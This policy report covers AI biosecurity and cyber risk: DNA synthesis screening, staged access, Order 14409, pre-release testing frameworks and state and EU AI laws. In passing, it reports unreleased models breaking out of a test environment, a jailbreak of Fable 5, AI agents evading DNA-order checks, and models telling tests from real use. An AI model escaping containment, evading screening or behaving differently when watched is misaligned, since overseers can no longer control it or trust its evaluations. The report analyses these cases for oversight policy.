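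Other trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular molecule. Hong and colleagues list it among studies with ten or fewer participants. Anthropic's 2025 trials tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon. The uplift ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Partly because of the Opus 4 result, Anthropic released that model under stricter safeguards.

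In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a trial with 20 participants in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared plans that novices wrote with help from Reflection's new model, Beam, with plans written with help from Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial does not support that conclusion, because 20 people are too few to rule out a considerable effect, and two models that help equally would also produce no difference.

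All of these trials may also have tested the wrong group, since none put experienced biologists in a laboratory with AI. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first, because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on several computer-based tasks, including evading the checks on DNA orders.

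The evidence suggests that AI already supplies much of the knowledge needed for biological misuse, but that a lack of laboratory skill still stops most novices. However, the laboratory trial used models more than a year old, and nobody has published a trial of that size with current ones. Governments can't safely assume that the skill barrier will last, which is a reason to control materials as well.

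### Why synthetic DNA is a bottleneck

Scientists once needed a sample of a virus to study it, but they can now order its genetic code in pieces from a company and rebuild it. The genetic material for a virus that scientists built from scratch in 2002 cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP) and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, whereas restrictions on most other supplies affect only a few kinds of threat. DNA orders are also unusually revealing because the supplier can see the sequence the customer wants, while a company that sells a pipette learns nothing about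 its purpose.

The market for gene-length DNA is fairly concentrated because long, accurate DNA is hard to make. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers worldwide, with about 33 percent in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

Suppliers screen orders with software that compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. This is cheap, and some of the tools are free. Checking the customer costs more, because somebody has to confirm who the buyer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible need. General progress in AI can lower that cost. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut it from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's.

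Even so, many suppliers screen poorly or not at all, because screening mostly benefits other people and a competitor that skips it can charge less. Two decades of voluntary measures haven't solved this problem.

### How much screening is enough

IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders, and 90 percent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen, each catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, and an attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. Screening would then catch 72 percent of dangerous orders. If only 20 percent of suppliers screened, it would catch 18 percent.

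A 72 percent chance of refusal wouldn't stop a persistent attacker if refusal had no other consequence. Three attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Suppliers therefore need to keep records and report suspicious orders, so that the first refusal can start an investigation.

IFP's own model also includes attackers who give up because they fear investigation. In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent brings almost no benefit, but results improve rapidly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars were equipped with it.

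The comparison is somewhat too hopeful, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a bioterrorist may need to succeed only once. But it does show why it matters to keep gaps in screening secret. IFP advises against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, since the list would also reveal which ones don't.

Western governments can achieve only so much alone because many suppliers are outside their jurisdiction. If the United States and the EU required all their suppliers to screen, they would cover about 36 percent of the world's gene-length suppliers, well below the level at which large gains appear in IFP's model. Adding China would bring the total to about 69 percent. Voluntary screening elsewhere could then raise it to 80 percent, but couldn't easily make up for a lack of screening in China.

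### American, British and European rules

The United States issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal research funding, and President Trump revoked that requirement in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House issued a replacement for it on November 5, 2026, 15 months after Trump's deadline.

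Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the conditions for certification. Suppliers must run orders of 50 or more genetic letters through screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

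NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the new rules much stronger than the 2024 framework they replace. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

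The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Certification may also weaken the secrecy that IFP wants, because researchers have to know which suppliers they may use. A law covering every supplier would remove this difficulty within the United States.

Older benchtop machines are another gap, because the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but doesn't require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The biologist Kevin Esvelt of MIT also objects to the 50-letter threshold, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and comes into full force in October 2027. NIST has a great deal to do before then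 and no assurance of enough money.

AI may make screening less reliable, because software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens can miss a new sequence that does the same harm. The earlier American framework was due to start judging sequences by their function on October 13, 2026, but officials still hadn't issued the promised guidance by October 2, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Under the November policy, NIST maintains both the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, so it can update them as models improve.

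Even advocates of DNA screening are unsure how long it will remain effective. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening. They report that screening gene-length DNA is no longer enough alone, because scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces. They also warn that AI agents may defeat many current checks. They are working on screening shorter pieces and on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers, which nobody they know of works on full-time. They would give screening less priority if it stopped being effective.

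Bills in both chambers of Congress would make screening mandatory. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar and would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed an open letter asking Congress to act (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Screening was easy for them to support because DNA suppliers, not AI developers, would do the work. But major American DNA suppliers also want a law, because it would bind their less careful competitors.

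Britain has so far had only voluntary guidance, published in 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law that would require suppliers to check customers and report suspicious orders. A British cost-benefit study cited by IFP estimates that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, but such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a pandemic, which nobody knows well.

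The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would mostly loosen rules to help European biotechnology companies grow, but it also includes screening, a narrow restriction on the industry's most dangerous product. Full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

American rules may influence foreign suppliers before their own governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP found one German supplier that had already started using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

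### When prevention fails

Surveillance shortens the time between the start of an outbreak and the response. If infections double every four days, a warning two weeks earlier means officials face an outbreak about one-eleventh the size. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, Britain is setting up the lab with up to £300 million from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its purpose is to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments.

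Vaccines and treatments protect people regardless of how an attacker obtained the pathogen, but they take a long time to develop and deliver. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. AI might find a promising vaccine in days, but companies would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it to billions of people. IFP therefore sees DNA screening mainly as a way to gain time for these defences.

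Several imperfect measures can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If model safeguards stopped 60 percent of attempts and screening independently stopped 72 percent of the rest, about 11 percent would get past both. But both could fail together if an attacker had an unrestricted open-weight model, which would have no safeguards on its answers and could also help the attacker look for weaknesses in screening.

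### Giving cyber defenders a head start

Cyber policy depends more on who gets a dangerous ability first, because software has no equivalent of a DNA order to screen. In *staged access*, a developer gives a strong model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, through a programme called Glasswing. Defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

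The advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about eight months if Fist and colleagues are right. How much it helps depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers can fix 20 a week. They would fix about 700 in eight months. At five a week they would fix about 175, and attackers with a comparable open model could then look for the other 825.

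How well staged access works also depends on who receives the model. Large software companies are obvious candidates, but a small hospital may run old programs and have nobody who could use a frontier model well. If the hospital's suppliers have access, their patches can protect it indirectly, but staged access does little for the hospital if those suppliers have gone out of business.

Governments that restrict an AI model too broadly can also keep defenders from using it. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline because of security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later. By July, officials were themselves planning to use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

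### The defence duties in Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, praises deregulation and lists specific defensive tasks. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritise defending military, national-security and civilian government systems. They also had to help states and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the organisations least likely to benefit from staged access without help.

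The order also brings staged access into government policy. Developers can voluntarily work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early, after the government has had a chance to test it.

Another 30-day task was to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and participation by AI companies and infrastructure operators is voluntary. It works in several steps:

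- Companies, open-source projects and agencies send in flaws that they have found.
- The clearinghouse coordinates searches so that several teams don't spend time on the same flaw.
- Engineers from government and industry confirm that each flaw is real and rank it by urgency.
- They help to prepare a repair, and the clearinghouse distributes it.

The arrangement could save much duplicated work, since many organisations use the same programs. But a collection of unrepaired flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it. In July officials were still building a system to share the flaws without leaking them.

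*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, criticised the order for not explaining how flaws found by AI would reach the defenders who need to act on them. Gold Eagle's design partly addresses this criticism, but the White House's launch announcement gives no figures for flaws repaired. Gold Eagle relied on a 2015 law on sharing cyber information that was due to expire in September 2026. An official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

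The order's funding provision also deserves criticism. It asks officials to look for grant money for people who develop AI that detects flaws, but by 2026 detection was already the part of the work that AI had sped up most.

### Why finding outruns fixing

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were publicly recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4 percent.

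Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, doubling the total doubles the number exploited, in this case to around 1,400. Some recent flaws may also prove useful to attackers later. But because the share is low, defenders who could identify the dangerous flaws in advance could leave more than 98 percent of the list for later. Ranking flaws well may therefore protect people more than finding additional ones.

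Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI has found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's November 2026 article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent. Some reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them, so the final rate could be much higher.

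The imbalance arises because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws, but a limited number of people must handle the findings. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* lists the remaining work as confirming the flaw, judging how dangerous it is, coordinating its disclosure and repairing it. HackerOne sells services for managing reported flaws, so it has an interest in emphasising this work, but the ledger supports its argument.

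If AI raised the number of valid reports of flaws in a software project from 40 a month to 400, and helped its maintainers raise their repairs from 40 to 100, they would still fall behind by 300 flaws a month. AI can write many of the repairs, but somebody who understands the program still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else. Then every organisation that uses the program has to install the repair.

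Publishing a patch can increase the risk to those who are slow to install it, because it draws attention to the flaw. That puts pressure on organisations to install patches before testing them properly. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 100 a year can expect an outage every two years. If it installs 2,000 a year with the same care, it can expect ten outages a year, and more if it cuts back on testing to keep up.

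Sometimes organisations shut systems down because they can't patch them quickly enough. In 2026 OpenAI's technology helped uncover a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* that 32 British government services went offline during the rush to deal with it. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that the government took sites down as a precaution and that nobody had reported a successful attack at the time. The shutdown may well have been the right decision, but the public lost services because of a discovery by defenders.

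A government that pays only for better detection could therefore increase both the backlog and the number of emergencies. It would probably do more good by paying maintainers of widely used open-source software, funding tests that show whether a patch is safe, and replacing old systems that nobody can repair. Paul reports that the British government had used AI to find 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems, but the number repaired would be a better measure of progress.

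### Who benefits first from faster AI

Whether a new AI ability helps defenders or attackers first depends largely on timing:

defenders' margin = time until attackers can use the ability − time defenders need to turn it into protection

If the margin is positive, most of the protection is in place before attackers can act. The table uses the eight-month lag of open-weight models as the attackers' delay. The defenders' times are invented but plausible.

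| What needs protection | Attackers' delay | Defenders' time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online service that its operator can update centrally | 8 months | 1 month | +7 months |
| Hospital equipment with software updates every two years | 8 months | 24 months | −16 months |
| A population that needs a new vaccine | 8 months | 36 months | −28 months |

Faster AI development can shorten both the attackers' delay and the defenders' update time, but not equally. Suppose it cuts the attackers' delay to four months. The online service still has three months to spare, even if its operator works no faster. The hospital's margin falls to −20 months unless faster AI also shortens its update cycle, which depends more on budgets, staff and safety checks than on AI.

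Faster AI helps defenders first where a competent team controls the software and can update it everywhere at once, but it helps attackers first where software is old, scattered or unmaintained. Staged access to AI delays attackers, and funding for repairs helps defenders fix software sooner.

The biological margin in the table understates how long today's novices would need. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that most would need much longer than eight months, since novices with access to a capable model still lacked laboratory skill. Experienced biologists might need less time. DNA screening, if it works, adds a further delay regardless of skill.

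Each of those delays could shrink before vaccines become much faster to make and distribute, so the order of policies matters more for biology than for well-maintained software. A government that wants to speed up AI in general has good reason to have screening in force first. The American screening policy will not be fully in force until October 2027.

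## Government testing and release rules for the most capable models

There is no checkpoint for loss of control as convenient as a DNA order, so governments examine the models themselves. *Pre-release access* means letting a government test a model before the developer releases it more widely. The American programme set up in 2026 concentrates on models' hacking skills, and it suits that hazard better than loss of control.

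### How a testing regime works

1. The government decides which models to cover. It can go by the computation used in training, by measured abilities or by the size of the developer.
2. Somebody runs the tests. This may be the developer, an auditor it hires, or a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.
3. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network without help, and for dangerous conduct, such as getting round an instruction to stop.
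4. They finish by a deadline or ask for more time.
5. Officials act on the result. They can clear the release, attach conditions, limit it to certain customers, delay it or forbid it.

A government can test models without having the power to act on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their models for voluntary testing before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories followed in May 2026, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). But CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, whatever it finds.

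Testing what a model can do is easier than testing how it will behave. A single break-in to a simulated network shows that a model has that ability, but a month of good behaviour doesn't show that it will always behave well. If a model tried to escape in 0.3 percent of runs, testers would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a million runs by customers would produce about 3,000 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

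A test shortly before release can also come too late. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were unreleased, so a check on releases would not have prevented the attack. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. If a company uses a model internally for two months and officials see it only for the last 30 days, the model runs for a month before anyone in government looks at it.

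### Compute or measured ability

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and officials can check the figure against chips and electricity bills. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange a training run to stay below the threshold, better algorithms can reach the same ability with less compute, and later training can add dangerous skills with little extra compute.

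If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year. An equally capable model trained then would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, but such models would stay above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for about two years. A lower threshold lasts longer, but it also covers more models that have become harmless by comparison with the frontier.

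A rule triggered by a model's tested abilities tracks the hazard directly. Further training made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at hacking than K3, and repeating the tests would reveal such a jump even if the extra training used little compute. But developers can't plan around the results because nobody knows them until the model exists, and an unskilled tester may fail to draw out an ability that a skilled attacker would find.

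Governments can use compute to decide which models to examine, and tests to decide which of those to restrict. De Mooy points out that American export rules worked similarly for decades. The government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 convinced many officials that they needed early access to such models. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days of access before release. Trump dropped it because he feared it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to drop the order, and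 withdrew his objection once the period was cut to 30 days.

The length of the wait matters if the purpose is to give defenders a head start. Maintainers who repair 20 serious flaws a week can repair about 260 in 90 days but only about 86 in 30 days. But a longer wait also delays customers' access to a useful product, and a developer that fears a three-month delay has more reason not to volunteer.

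Trump signed the shorter version, Order 14409, on June 2. Section 3 of its text in the Federal Register sets up the process:

- Agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking skills.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days.
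- Developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next.

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for a public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. A model could in principle stay restricted to those partners indefinitely. Under the order, Section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

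### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. In a letter that Anthropic received on June 12, it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos and was less capable in hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody.

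Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. It says that officials described the method only verbally, that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

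Officials gave a different account. According to the Atlantic Council, one told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another said the model should stay locked down until national-security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for a short delay, but it would have been stronger if other available models could not do the same thing, and the government published no evidence on whether they could.

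The legal basis was weak. Export law lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Customers send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but argues that it would probably fail because export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as handing it over. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued on June 23.

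Commerce let selected partners use the models again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to DW. The government could not have required these commitments under a voluntary order. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

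### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 by releasing the model to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the companies' names with officials.

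OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and should not become the long-term default. The administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8. By then officials had been seeing previews of GPT-5.6 since late May, or for about six weeks. The order's 30-day limit therefore did little to restrain them, partly because the formal process did not yet exist.

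Officials finished designing that process at the start of August and described it to companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. This lets testers examine the safeguards that customers will encounter, but they see the model later, after more internal use.

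The framework leaves out open models, partly for a practical reason: a voluntary agreement cannot constrain Chinese developers, who make many of the best ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The administration could still restrict Chinese models through procurement or trade rules.

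But the exemption also covers American developers, and it applies to the releases for which early testing is most valuable. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. Companies that publish a model's weights avoid a review that can take weeks for an equally dangerous closed model. Supporters of open models, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that wide access improves security because more people can inspect and use the models. That argument supports releasing most open models, but it does not show that testing them first would be harmful.

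The framework was still secret in the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November officials refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite a September agreement with the group that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

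### Too much power or too little

Critics call this licensing without a statute. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that OpenAI accepted limits two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that other companies will draw the same lesson. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. A president with a secret standard could delay a critic's model and approve a friend's without outsiders being able to tell.

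Loesel, who writes for the free-market James Madison Institute, worries that such a system could turn into licensing, as it did in China. China began in 2022 by requiring platforms to register their algorithms, but regulators then withheld registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel would rely only on CAISI's voluntary tests. Loesel is right to warn about regulators' discretion, although China's rules always covered political content and a narrow test of hacking skill need not.

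Other critics think the system is too weak. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies in charge of designing the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. If the testers haven't finished after 30 days, the developer can legally release the model. Since the classified test measures hacking ability, a model could pass it and still be dangerous in biology or difficult to control.

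The administration's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, argues that formal regulation would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials also want companies to share sensitive information, and companies may be more willing to share it with a partner than with a regulator. Classifying the tests also makes sense because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

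These arguments justify flexible thresholds and secret test questions, but not hiding which abilities trigger a review or how a company can get out of one. Both sides' complaints can be valid, because the government can take very strong action against one company on short notice but has very little routine oversight of the rest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a large say. It could bring more consistency, but its members would have an interest in rules that suit the largest laboratories.

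A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals more directly with controlling AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence." Several large technology companies signed it on September 29, promising to monitor models during training as well as after release and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check the work. At a meeting on December 3, signatories agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

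The accord covers the right period, but companies face no penalty for breaking it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common test. Two auditors could therefore examine similar models and reach different verdicts for reasons outsiders cannot check.

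### What California, New York and the EU require

California, New York and the European Union instead rely on published laws that make developers responsible for most of the testing. Almost the same conditions trigger California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because New York amended its law to resemble California's. The amendments also removed a ban, included in the version New York's legislature first passed, on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

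| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger for the fullest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
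| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
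| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

None of the three makes a developer wait for official approval before release. They differ most in what happens after release. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and order the company to restrict or recall it. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

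Although its fines are small, SB 53 has significant provisions on loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries give California some information about unreleased models, while Order 14409 provides little. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control.

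All three laws apply to open models that meet their thresholds. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are in its systemic-risk class. A federal law could still change the American rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would override only weaker state laws.

### What makes a release rule targeted

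Even a release rule aimed at a specific hazard can slow AI development generally if companies can't tell when it applies or how long it will last. A published threshold, a time limit, a legal basis and a right of appeal help to prevent this.

| | Order 14409 and its framework | June export controls | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days, with no stated result if it passes | None | No wait before release | No wait before release |
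| Legal basis | None needed while it is voluntary | Disputed | State law | EU law |
| Appeal | None | Only by going to court | Courts decide on fines | EU courts |

A published threshold lets a developer predict, before it finishes training a model, whether it will face a review. It also limits favouritism, because outsiders can see whether officials treat similar models alike. De Mooy would publish the categories of ability that matter and the standard of evidence, and keep only the technical tests secret. A law that sets a threshold needs a way to update it, because a fixed number of operations will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

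A time limit has little effect unless something happens when it expires. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model at that point unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The Atlantic Council would let emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. However, an understaffed agency could run out of time, and a dangerous model could be released by default. A law could reduce that risk by pausing the time limit while a developer withholds information and by giving the agency enough testers to finish.

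The law behind a restriction determines how precisely it can target the danger. Commerce wanted to keep hacking capabilities from attackers, but the law it used restricts access by nationality, so the order cut off American hospitals and banks along with everyone else. A statute written for AI could let officials disable one capability, require a better safeguard or limit a model to vetted customers. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding from CAISI before Commerce can restrict anything, with notice to Congress within 48 hours when an order suspends a model already in public use. Anthropic says it supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

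A company needs written reasons to appeal a restriction, since it can't dispute a finding it hasn't seen. The appeal also has to be quick. If a model stays near the frontier for six months and a court takes a year, the model will have fallen behind by the time the company wins. A small panel with security clearances could hear the technical evidence within days, while the restriction stayed in place.

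SB 53 does well on these tests but cannot stop a dangerous release, so a well-targeted rule can still be too weak. The EU combines clear procedures with a power to withdraw models, but its low compute threshold covers many models far behind the frontier. None of the four features helps much against loss of control if the rule applies only at release. The America First Policy Institute suggests that companies disclose a model as soon as it matches or beats their best existing one on the government's test, whether or not they plan to sell it. If that test also covered attempts to escape or resist correction, officials could examine the model near the start of its internal use.

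## What safety rules cost in innovation and what they add to trust

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has warned that formal regulation would strangle growth, which assumes that safety rules are expensive. Many supporters of rules believe instead that people and firms will adopt AI faster if they have reason to trust it. Economists have measured the cost of several older regulations in some detail. The evidence on trust is thinner, and most of it concerns what people say they would do.

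### How a rule can slow innovation

| Channel | How it works | What a narrow rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance | Staff, lawyers and auditors do work the company would not otherwise pay for | Only a few companies pay |
| Delay | Products reach customers later | Nothing, for the companies it covers |
| Uncertainty | Investors and managers hold back because they can't tell what the rule requires | Little, unless the rule is also clear |
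| Deterred entry | Founders never start a company or launch a product | Avoids most of this if it exempts small developers |
| Advantage to large firms | Fixed costs weigh more on small firms | The same exemption helps, but firms may try to stay below the threshold |

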